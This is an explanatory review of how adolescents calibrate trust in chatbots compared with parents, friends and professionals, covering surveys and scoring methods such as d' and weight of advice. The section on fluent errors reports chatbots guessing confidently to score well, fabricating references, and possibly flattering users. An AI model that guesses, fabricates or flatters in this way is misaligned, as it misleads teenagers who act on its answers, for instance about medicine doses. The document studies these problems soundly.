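# How adolescents calibrate trust in conversational AI compared with human informants

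## What it means for trust to match reliability

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a source of information and how often that source is right. Researchers have studied it in pilots, factory operators and small children. It now matters for teenagers too, because they ask chatbots questions they could also ask a friend, parent, teacher or doctor.

An informant is any source, human or machine, that a person can ask for information or advice. An informant's reliability is how often it is right on a given kind of question. Trust is the willingness to accept an informant's answers and act on them. Reliability is therefore a property of the informant, while trust is a state of the person asking. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) also distinguishes a user's state of mind from the properties of a system. Hardly anyone can look up an informant's reliability,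 so people judge it by cues, which are features of the informant or the answer, such as past accuracy, a confident tone or a label.

### A question about a medicine

A 14-year-old with a cold and a headache took a cold remedy at lunchtime and wants to know whether she can also take paracetamol. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so the right answer is to check the packet and, if it lists paracetamol, to take no more for now.

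Suppose she asks a chatbot, and the answer is that paracetamol is fine with any cold remedy. If she accepts this wrong answer, that is over-reliance, and less trust would have served her better. Now suppose the chatbot's answer is correct, but someone has told her that chatbots make everything up, so she copies a friend and takes two tablets. She has rejected a right answer, which is under-reliance, and more trust would have kept her safe.

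General suspicion is a poor remedy because it leads people to reject right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 such questions right. A girl who accepts every answer accepts 10 wrong ones. If she rejects half of the answers without being able to tell good ones from bad, she can expect to accept 5 wrong answers and reject 45 right ones. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites an audit in which physicians judged 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe. That is far too many to accept every answer without question. Whether it justifies refusing to ask at all depends on who else is available and how often they are wrong.

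The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on automation. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See mention pilots who left the autopilot in charge while it crashed their Airbus, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. They call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short distrust. They add that trust can be right on average but have poor resolution, as when someone trusts a good source and a bad one almost equally. People can also trust one function of a machine and not another, so a teenager might sensibly rely on a chatbot for algebra but not for the contents of a particular cold remedy.

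Matching trust to reliability presupposes a right answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker who follows a correct recommendation for the shorter path, finds no shelter there from a storm, slips and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance, but following it may still have been a bad decision, since the hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Researchers can check what an AI says about the contents of a cold remedy and score a teenager's trust against that. If a girl asks whether to tell her mother how often she gets headaches, there is no established answer to score against, and the conversation may itself change what she wants. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied calibration far beyond the problems it suits. Their objection holds for teenagers' personal questions,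 where a calibration score can cover only the factual parts of the advice.

Kubsch would instead judge calibration by how people use the evidence they have, because no reader can see a system's true reliability. On that view, a girl is well calibrated if she believes a wrong answer that nothing she knows contradicts, but not if she believes a right answer because it sounded confident. This is a fairer way to judge her reasoning, but the match between trust and reliability is a better measure of whether she is safe, because taking a double dose does the same harm however reasonable her belief was.

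### Believing, acting and confiding

An adolescent can trust a chatbot by believing its answer, acting on that answer, or confiding in the chatbot, and may do one of these without the others.

People can understand an answer without believing it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that listeners follow a message as if they were going to accept it, while a parallel process checks whether they should. They call this checking epistemic vigilance, and it protects people against misinformation. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still keep an eye on one another.

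People do not always act on an answer they believe. A teenager may believe that paracetamol is safe but not take it because there is none in the house, or take it despite doubting the answer because her head hurts. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and in their account time, effort and self-confidence affect whether trust leads to reliance. Researchers can measure reported trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting how often people follow advice, and the results can differ.

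In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) had 94 Italian children aged 3 to 9 play a guessing game with either a person or a small humanoid robot. The children thought the robot had much less of a mind than the person, but they followed its guesses about as readily, so their opinion of the robot was a poor guide to their behavior.

An adolescent confides when she discloses something private, such as that her headaches began when she stopped sleeping, and why she stopped. In doing so she risks exposure or judgement, which are bigger worries than getting a wrong fact. She might confide in a chatbot and still check its facts, or believe everything a pharmacist tells her but never confide in them.

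Some evidence for this separation comes from adults. In *Predicting Engagement With Conversational Agents in Mental Health Therapy*, Guglielmucci and Di Basilio (2025) asked psychology students in Rome how willing they would be to have psychotherapy from an AI alone. Among the 735 students analysed, willingness rose with epistemic trust, roughly the tendency to take a chatbot's information as accurate and safe (odds ratio 1.75). It also rose with the fear of sharing personal matters with a helping professional (odds ratio 1.09, on a different scale). Some students may therefore have been more willing to use an AI because they were afraid of opening up to a person, however accurate they thought the AI was. The study doesn't fully separate the two, though, because one statement in the trust questionnaire was about usually asking AI for advice on personal problems, which is close to confiding.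 Guglielmucci and Di Basilio also hold that in therapy, trust in the message and trust in the messenger are inseparable. That may well be true of therapy, but it is much less plausible for a factual question, such as one about paracetamol.

### Competence and good intentions

A good informant must know the answer and be willing to share it honestly. Sperber and colleagues call these conditions competence and benevolence, and stress that both vary with the topic and the occasion. In their invented example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but not when she has one to sell. The girl's friend means well but knows nothing about paracetamol, while the sellers of the cold remedy know exactly what is in it but have a reason to want her to buy it. Judging each informant afresh on each topic takes effort, so people often settle for a general impression of trustworthiness, and can end up trusting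 a friend's medical advice because the friend is kind.

Judgements of competence apply fairly well to chatbots, but judgements of benevolence do not, because software has no intentions towards the teenager using it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) notes the same problem with judging integrity. Teenagers can still ask about the motives of the company behind the chatbot, which may gain when they keep talking. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the American Psychological Association, Prinstein (2025) raised this concern about AI toys for small children, whose early ideas of a relationship may form around "an algorithm designed for engagement".

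Older students appear to choose different informants for factual and personal matters. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian undergraduates, with a mean age of 19, to choose a guide for each of 30 situations, ranging from finding the year of the light bulb's invention to wanting revenge on someone. The options were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Adults took 35 per cent of the choices and AI chatbots 28 per cent. Students favoured AI in the factual situations and humans in the social and moral ones. They chose without seeing answers from any of the guides, so the study did not test whether their trust matched the guides' reliability. Students with less trust in peers, adults and priests picked AI more often, which suggests that trust in a chatbot depends partly on trust in other people.

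### How a chatbot can be wrong in fluent prose

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to an enormous body of text until it can generate new text with the same patterns. In post-training, they adjust it to give more useful answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining would produce errors even if every training text were true. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the date appears once or never in that text, the model has next to nothing to distinguish it from 364 other dates that would fit the same sentence. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used to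 classify statements as valid or invalid, would misclassify them. For facts without a pattern, they derive a rule of thumb that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

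Post-training can reduce such errors, but it still leaves models with an incentive to guess. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right therefore earns a quarter of a point on average, so developers who tune their models for high scores get models that guess. Training on human ratings also makes answers more confident, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), probably because confident answers look more helpful to raters.

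Developers could make a model's wording reflect more of its uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of that uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If developers don't use these signals, a model may make a general statement about paracetamol, which many web pages repeat, in the same tone as a statement about the contents of one obscure remedy, although the general statement is much more likely to be right.

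Her mother, asked the same question, might say "I think so, let me look at the box", and the hesitation would be a useful cue. According to Kubsch, listeners can normally also weigh a human speaker's identity, interests, reputation, past record, and the chain of people the claim came from. Her mother will also be there tomorrow, and people who mislead someone they see regularly tend to face consequences later. A chatbot's answer is fluent but comes without most of these grounds for trust. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that people read fluency and confidence as signs of reliability. Chatbots produce both with very little effort and lose little reputation when the content is false.

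Chatbots also imitate some of the missing signals. A typed "I'm not sure" may not reflect any real uncertainty, and a sentence that sounds like a caring friend places no one under any obligation. References also need checking, because a fabricated one looks exactly like a real one. Kubsch cites a test in which a leading model drafted research proposals without access to the literature, and 44.5 per cent of the references were fabricated.

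Kubsch concludes that when someone tries to judge a chatbot as a source, "nothing real remains for them to grip". That seems too strong, because a teenager who uses the same chatbot every day builds up a record of its mistakes, provided she finds out about them. Human signals are not very reliable either. Sperber and colleagues review evidence that people struggle to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when the speaker is a three-year-old child. The difference between judging a person and judging a chatbot is probably greatest on questions where the teenager never learns whether the answer was right.

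### The ages of adolescence

*Stages of Adolescence*, a guide for parents by Allen and Waterman from the American Academy of Pediatrics, divides adolescence into early (ages 10 to 13), middle (14 to 17) and late (18 to 21) stages. Early adolescents tend to think in black and white. Middle adolescents can consider the larger picture and reason through why to avoid a risk, but strong emotion often overrides that reasoning in the moment. Late adolescents usually control their impulses better and may judge risks more accurately.

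The age boundaries of adolescence are conventions. *Exploring adolescence as a key life history stage in bioarchaeology* gives the World Health Organization's range as 10 to 19, while Prinstein's testimony extends adolescence to about 25. *The intersection and developmental trajectory of morning cortisol and testosterone*, a study of autistic and neurotypical youth, ends the early stage at 14 instead of 13, which would move the girl with the headache into a different group. Because a study of "adolescents" can involve 11-year-olds or university students, the ages tested are more informative than the label.

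Findings from young children do not transfer to any of these groups without new evidence. In experiments that Sperber and colleagues review, three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, and four-year-olds can predict that an incompetent informant will be less reliable. The basic skill is in place years before adolescence, but those experiments used simple choices between people. Prinstein also warns that toddlers are unlikely to recognise that a chatbot is not human, while a 15-year-old presumably faces a different difficulty. The direction of a preference may also change with age. In a guessing game run by Di Dio and colleagues, 3-year-olds leaned towards trusting the human and 7-year-olds towards the robot, but these were only trends in groups of 22 and 25 children, with no substantial difference overall. They cannot be safely extrapolated to age 14.

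Adults' trust is an unsafe guide to adolescents' trust for other reasons too. People check claims against what they already know, and adults usually know more about medicines than adolescents do. Allen and Waterman note that many middle adolescents argue more with their parents and spend more time with friends. A mother's advice may therefore carry a different weight at 14 than at 35.

In a June 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned that adolescents "may struggle to distinguish" a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding (quoted in Gallagher, 2025, *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*). It also warned that they are less likely to question a chatbot's accuracy and intent, according to The Learning Scientists' *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*. Both warnings are plausible. To measure the difference between teenagers and adults, researchers would have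 to show both groups the same answers and count how many each group accepts.

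## What teenagers ask chatbots and whom else they ask

A researcher who wants to compare teenagers' trust in a chatbot with their trust in people must first choose questions that teenagers actually ask and people they would actually go to. Few 14-year-olds have to decide whether to trust their mother or ChatGPT about a capital city, so a quiz on capitals would be easy to score but unrealistic. Surveys are the best guide to both choices, but they are weaker evidence about trust itself, because pollsters mostly ask young people what they have done and seldom whether they believed the answer.

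### What they ask

Searching for information and getting help with schoolwork are the most common uses of chatbots among American teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, which the US polling organisation Pew Research Center ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. Of those surveyed, 57 per cent had used chatbots to search for information, 54 per cent to get help with schoolwork and 47 per cent for fun. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16 per cent) or for emotional support or advice (12 per cent). The schoolwork included researching a topic (48 per cent), editing something they had written (35 per cent) and solving maths problems (43 per cent), which are the easiest of the three for an experimenter to score.

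Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers more personal questions. The US non-profit, which rates media for families and campaigns for stronger protections, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. Among those who used AI, 57 per cent had asked it about their health or body, 49 per cent had asked about decisions on their future, and 37 per cent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. All three uses rise with age. The share who had asked about health rises from 42 per cent at ages 9 to 12 to 60 per cent at 13 to 15 and 75 per cent at 16 and 17.

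These shares are much higher than Pew's, partly because they exclude children who never use AI. Common Sense Media also defined AI broadly, to include the summaries that search engines put above their results. A 16-year-old who searched Google for a symptom and read the summary could truthfully report using AI for health advice without ever opening a chatbot.

Neither organisation's list of purposes includes risky choices, such as whether to get into a car with a friend who has been drinking. Some teenagers evidently ask chatbots about social dilemmas. One told Common Sense Media, "Sometimes we use it for advice on friends or dating or whatever."

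Real questions also tend to be messier than survey categories. A 15-year-old in Texas, interviewed for NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would still be fine. He could work out the answer to the second question from his marks, but the first was a request for comfort, and scoring the reply for accuracy would miss most of what he wanted from it.

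### Whom they would ask first

Common Sense Media asked all 1,204 children whom they would turn to first, "if given the choice", on each of four topics.

| Topic | Trusted adult | Friend | AI chatbot | Someone else | No one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork or homework | 58% | 15% | 23% | 1% | 2% |
| Health or body | 73% | 8% | 12% | 2% | 5% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 32% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
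| Decisions about the future | 75% | 14% | 5% | 1% | 5% |

Adults are young people's most common first choice on every topic. The second most common is a chatbot for schoolwork and health, and a friend for feelings and the future. An experiment about homework should therefore compare a chatbot with a teacher or parent, while one about a falling-out should include a friend, because a third of young people would turn to a friend first.

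Older children were much more likely to turn to a chatbot first for help with schoolwork. A chatbot was the first choice of 14 per cent of children aged 9 to 12, 25 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 and 38 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. For health questions, the shares were 9, 11 and 19 per cent.

Far more teenagers have asked AI about their health than would choose to ask a chatbot first. About 92 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds use AI, and three-quarters of those users have asked it about their health, or roughly 69 per cent of the age group. Only 19 per cent would ask a chatbot first. Many of the others presumably ask it second, or when the adult they would prefer is asleep, at work or likely to be cross. The phrase "if given the choice" removes those obstacles, so the answers show whom teenagers prefer but are a poor guide to whom they will actually consult.

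The answer options hide some distinctions too. "A trusted adult" covered parents, teachers and counsellors, so the answers don't show whether a teenager with a rash would rather ask her father or the school nurse. Doctors were not among the examples, and web search was not an option, although it is probably the closest rival to a chatbot for many factual questions. The pollsters also reached the children through their parents, who had to agree to the survey. A child who answers with a parent nearby may be a little more inclined to choose "a trusted adult".

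British teenagers likewise report relying on their parents. Rojas (2026), in *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*, describes a Google survey of more than 6,000 UK teenagers, published in November 2026. Over 80 per cent said they would turn to their parents with problems such as cyberbullying or a breach of privacy. Two-thirds used AI tools at least a couple of times a week, and 18 per cent had chatted to AI "as a friend". Google sells AI products to this age group's families and schools, so it benefits if teenagers appear sensible and their parents watchful. That doesn't justify discarding the figures, but parents also have an obvious advantage over chatbots in dealing with cyberbullying, because they can ring the school.

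### Five answers to one question about feelings

Surveys of chatbot use for emotional and mental health support give widely different results. The most careful US estimate comes from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026). *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 19.2 per cent of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice. The research organisation RAND ran the survey in November 2025, and had found 13.1 per cent a year earlier. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the question covered advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", so even help with nerves before a driving test would count.

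The Jed Foundation, a US suicide prevention charity, reported a figure three times as high. It surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school pupils between October 2025 and April 2026, and in a preliminary account said that nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely (Jed Foundation, 2026). Its October announcement, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), gives the share as "more than half" and adds feeling overwhelmed to the list. The pupils came from 21 schools and districts that had enrolled in the charity's own programmes, so they are not a national sample.

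*AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3 per cent of adolescents in a study in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support, mostly in addition to other help.

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandle | Adolescents in England | Turning to chatbots for mental health support | Nearly 3% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, ages 13–17 | Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
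| McBain and colleagues | US, ages 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, AI users only | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| The Jed Foundation | US pupils in its partner schools | Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

Real differences between countries and age groups may account for some of this spread, but the wording of the questions probably accounts for more. A pupil who uses AI when she is sad may not be discussing her feelings or seeking advice. She might be making silly pictures to cheer herself up, or finishing an essay. Differences in wording may also explain why the findings on age conflict. The Jed Foundation found that middle school pupils were more likely than high school pupils to use AI when they felt low, whereas Common Sense Media found that discussing feelings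 with AI becomes more common with age, and McBain and colleagues found the same pattern for seeking advice. In McBain and colleagues' analysis, the odds of use (users divided by non-users) were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, although with so few users the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to nearly 7.

Of the young people who had sought mental health advice from chatbots, 91.7 per cent rated it somewhat or very helpful. This is weak evidence that the advice was reliable, because the figure rests on about 190 people, most of whom had no way to find out whether the advice was sound. A teenager who feels calmer after a conversation can call it helpful even if one of the facts in it was wrong. RAND adds that the high rating may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. Psychiatric News Alert's *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health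 Advice* (2026) notes that the researchers did not assess the quality of the advice or ask which chatbot gave it.

The most important finding for choosing human alternatives is that 63.3 per cent of these users had told no one they were asking a chatbot. For some of them, the realistic alternative may have been asking nobody, so that belongs among the options in an experiment. Offering only a chatbot and a kind, available school counsellor would overstate how often teenagers turn to counsellors, because outside the laboratory they might never have approached one. Many users do have professional contact, however, and those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had nearly twice the odds of also having asked a chatbot.

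### What they say about AI's reliability

Pew came closer to measuring trust when it asked teenagers whether today's AI would do better or worse than people who do certain tasks for a living. On teaching a skill, 34 per cent expected AI to do better and 26 per cent worse. On making a hiring decision, only 15 per cent expected AI to do better and 47 per cent worse. More also expected AI to do worse than better at making a medical diagnosis, and a quarter were unsure. Teenagers evidently don't regard AI as equally good at everything, which is a first step toward calibration. But they were comparing AI with professionals. A girl may rate a doctor above a chatbot and still rate the chatbot above her best friend, who is often easier to reach than a doctor.

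Common Sense Media asked 9- to 17-year-olds whether the statement that AI can tell truth from falsehood was true or false. Forty-two per cent said it was true, 35 per cent said it was false and 23 per cent didn't know. Among those who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works, 37 per cent answered "false", so confidence in their own knowledge made almost no difference.

Common Sense Media scores "false" as the correct answer and concludes that most children overestimate AI. The scoring is debatable because a chatbot that answers most homework questions correctly does separate truth from falsehood in some practical sense, and a 13-year-old who ticks "true" may mean no more than that. The statement also includes no number that a researcher could compare with a chatbot's reliability.

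In Google's UK survey, 77 per cent of teenagers said they often or always pause to ask themselves if online material is trustworthy. This self-reported epistemic vigilance concerns online content in general, and the survey did not test it. The figure may be inflated, because few people of any age like to describe themselves as gullible.

How often teenagers use chatbots is a poor measure of how much they trust them. Mann's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes a separate survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, in which 36 per cent of 9-year-olds and 73 per cent of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. Yet only 11 per cent of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot". Mann suggests that young people may treat it like a search engine or word processor. Just as people use tools they don't enjoy, they can use sources they don't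 much believe, particularly when they need a quick answer for homework.

### Who turns to chatbots more

Unhappy and lonely children are more likely to turn to a chatbot first when they want to talk about feelings. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 14 per cent of those who often felt lonely did so, compared with 3 per cent of those who hardly ever or never did. The share was 16 per cent among children who rated their happiness at 6 or below out of 10, and 2 per cent among those who rated it 9 or 10. Most children in the unhappiest group would still go to a person first.

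Of the children who used AI daily, 27 per cent would take a health question to a chatbot first, compared with 12 per cent of all children. A quarter of children who had discussed their feelings with AI agreed that it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do, compared with 3 per cent of other AI users. McBain and colleagues found that the odds of having sought mental health advice from a chatbot were about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men.

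None of these associations establishes cause. Lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots, or chatbot use may make teenagers lonelier. A third factor could also cause both. For example, a teenager whose parents work nights has less company and fewer people to ask. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that its data cannot establish the direction either. Pupils who used AI when in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, but their distress may have begun before they used a chatbot. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest influence in both directions. To separate the two, researchers need to follow the same teenagers over time, or change something about their chatbot use and compare them with a group whose use stays the same.

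These findings also don't establish how well teenagers calibrate their trust. A lonely girl who asks a chatbot first may trust it no more than her classmates do and simply have nobody else to ask. If she does trust it more, she may be right to. A chatbot may well be more reliable than her friends on an algebra problem, in which case it is the classmates who prefer to ask one another whose trust is poorly calibrated.

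### How findings change in the retelling

It is easy to mistake teenagers' willingness to talk to a chatbot for trust in its advice. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) describes the organization's survey of teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or character. In a presentation of the results from the 758 users, Robb headed one slide with the finding that a third of them "choose AI companions over humans for serious conversations". The chart beneath is captioned "Teen trust in information or advice from AI companions", but its answer options run from never to frequently, which fits the heading, so the caption is probably a mistake.

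Someone who copied the caption would report that a third of users trust companions' advice, but the teenagers were describing whom they talked to. "Yes" also included those who had done it once or twice, so a single serious conversation was enough to put a teenager in that third. She might have chosen the companion because it would not tell her mother, because it was two in the morning, or because she was embarrassed. She can also speak more freely to a chatbot because she doesn't take its opinion very seriously.

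Headlines also obscure which group a percentage describes. In February 2026, the Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reported that 12 per cent of young people with mental health struggles had used generative AI for support. MindSite News' headline, *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, omits that condition, and the interviewees were aged 13 to 24, so some were well past adolescence. Psychiatric News Alert's "One in Five Adolescents" comes from the sample of 12- to 21-year-olds in which the oldest were the heaviest users. A researcher recruiting 13-year-olds should therefore expect noticeably fewer than one in five to be users.

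Teenagers may misremember or hold back when asked about their chatbot use, and reporting their answers accurately does not correct for this. Parents' reports are not much help as a check, since about half of the parents in Pew's survey said their teenager used chatbots, while 64 per cent of the teenagers said they did. Rojas cites research by the UK charity Childnet in which 41 per cent of teenagers thought their peers relied heavily on AI for emotional support, but only 14 per cent said they themselves used it to discuss things they could not talk about with anyone else. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that teenagers either exaggerate their peers' use or play down their own.

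A better survey question would name the topic and put the informants in conflict, such as "ChatGPT says you can take these two medicines together and your mother says you can't. What would you do?" That would at least be about trust, but the answers would still only be teenagers' predictions of their own behaviour, made when they aren't ill and deciding whether to take the medicines.

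## How to score trust against reliability

Researchers can study how teenagers treat a chatbot's advice by showing them answers the researchers know to be right or wrong and recording which ones the teenagers accept. Several scores can summarise the results, and different scores can rank the same two students differently.

### Two error rates

In a hypothetical experiment, a chatbot answers 20 health questions and gets 15 right and 5 wrong. Two students accept or reject each answer. Student A accepts 14 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, while student B accepts 13 right answers and 1 wrong one.

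The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that a student accepts, which is 4 out of 5 (80 per cent) for A and 1 out of 5 (20 per cent) for B. The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that a student rejects, which is 1 out of 15 (7 per cent) for A and 2 out of 15 (13 per cent) for B. B judges 17 of the 20 answers correctly. A judges 15 correctly, the same number as a student who accepted every answer.

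A's four wrong acceptances also make up 22 per cent of the answers A accepted and 20 per cent of all the answers. Both figures would fall if the chatbot improved, even if A got no better at spotting errors, so they are poor measures of A's judgement.

Suppose both students fill in a questionnaire with statements such as "I trust this chatbot's answers". A accepted 18 answers and B accepted 14, so A would probably agree more strongly and get the higher trust score. But the chatbot is right 75 per cent of the time, and B's acceptance rate of 70 per cent is closer to that than A's 90 per cent. B is therefore better calibrated, and most of the answers B accepted were also correct.

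A close match on average isn't enough. Suppose a third student accepts 12 of the 15 right answers and 4 of the 5 wrong ones. The student's overall acceptance rate of 80 per cent is close to the chatbot's 75 per cent accuracy, but the student is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, which Lee and See call poor resolution.

### Sensitivity and bias

With signal detection theory, researchers can separately measure how well students tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers in general. The theory assumes that each answer seems more or less sound to the student. Right answers tend to seem sounder, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones. The student accepts any answer that seems sounder than some cut-off.

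Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression that right answers leave and the average impression that wrong answers leave. Researchers calculate it from the two acceptance rates:

d' = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1 and 16 per cent gives about −1. For student A, d' is 1.50 − 0.84, or about 0.66. For student B it is 1.11 − (−0.84), or about 1.95. A student who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has a d' of 0.

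Response bias, written c, measures where the student puts the cut-off. It is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed, so a negative c means the student leans towards accepting.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 7% | 13% |
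| Sensitivity (d') | 0.66 | 1.95 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.17 | −0.13 |

The distinction matters most when someone tries to change teenagers' trust. Suppose a teacher warns A that chatbots make things up, and A becomes more suspicious but no better at spotting errors. If c rises to 0 and d' stays at 0.66, A's over-reliance rate falls from 80 to about 37 per cent, but the under-reliance rate rises from 7 to about 37 per cent, and A can expect to judge fewer than 13 of the 20 answers correctly, down from 15. A study that reported only over-reliance would make the warning look like a success.

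With so few wrong answers, d' is unstable. If B had accepted two wrong answers instead of one, B's d' would have dropped from 1.95 to 1.36. The formula also fails when a student accepts all or none of the right answers, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each count of accepted answers and 1 to each total. In this experiment, the correction would give a student who accepts everything a d' of about 0.48, although that student has shown no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A's corrected d' would be only slightly higher, at 0.64.

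One solution is to include more wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults six multiple-choice questions each and had the chatbot answer three correctly and three incorrectly. Equal numbers make the two error rates equally precise. But three answers of each kind are far too few to score one person, so researchers have to pool results across participants. Teenagers might also notice that a chatbot is wrong half the time and become warier of it than of the one on their phone.

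### The cost of an error

When most answers are right, it is usually better to lean towards accepting them than to have a c of 0, which leans neither way. In the hypothetical experiment, the chatbot gives three right answers for every wrong one, so a c of 0 is best only if accepting a wrong answer does exactly three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Students should accept more readily if it does less harm than that, as it may with homework, and be stricter if it does more, as it would with a double dose of paracetamol.

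Neither the error rates nor d' accounts for the harm an error could do. Suppose A's four wrong acceptances are about how long colds last, while B's single one is about taking two medicines together. If researchers give the medicine error 10 points and every other error, including wrong rejections, 1 point, A scores 5 and B scores 12, so B now looks worse. The choice of 10 is debatable, so researchers should set the weights before they see the results.

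### How far advice moves an answer

Many questions have a number for an answer, and people often move part of the way towards advice without fully accepting or rejecting it. The weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student guesses that a bottle of cola contains 40 grams of sugar. A chatbot gives an answer of 60 grams, and the student settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.75, so the student moved three-quarters of the way to the chatbot's answer. A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and 1 means the student adopted it. The score is undefined when the first answer equals the advice. It can also take odd values when the two are close, since a student who starts at 59, reads 60 and ends at 57 gets a weight of −2.

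A weight of 0.75 can be sensible or foolish, depending on the true amount. If the bottle contains 58 grams, the student's error shrinks from 18 grams to 3, but if it contains 42, the error grows from 2 grams to 13.

The best weight for a student to give advice depends on the typical errors of both the student and the adviser. If those errors are independent, and neither party tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is the square of the student's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. A student who is usually off by about 20 grams, advised by a chatbot that is usually off by about 10, should give the advice a weight of 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8. A classmate who is also usually off by about 10 should give the same advice a weight of only 0.5. If both students give it a weight of 0.75, they get the same weight-of-advice score, but that weight is nearly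 right for the first student and too high for the classmate.

The same formula works for comparing informants. If the first student's mother is usually off by about 20 grams, the right weight for her advice is 0.5. A student who gives both the chatbot and the mother a weight of 0.75 trusts the chatbot about the right amount but trusts the mother too much.

### What the student already knew

A student can agree with a chatbot without relying on it. Suppose student B already knew the answers to 10 of the 15 questions that the chatbot got right and 4 of the 5 that it got wrong. B's high d' would then reflect knowledge of health much more than skill at judging chatbots. That knowledge still protects B from the chatbot's errors about health, but it wouldn't help on an unfamiliar topic.

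Researchers can separate trust from reliability by asking for the student's own answer before showing the chatbot's, then counting how often students switch from a wrong answer to a right one and from a right answer to a wrong one. Answering first changes the situation, though, because a student who has just committed to an answer has thought more about the problem than one who went straight to the chatbot.

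A first answer may not exist. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues point out that students learning something new often consult AI because they have no answer yet. In a field study run in autumn 2023, they analysed 315 conversations between 182 college students and ChatGPT about quiz problems in subjects such as chemistry and economics. They coded each conversation yes or no on four points: whether ChatGPT was correct, whether its response addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was correct.

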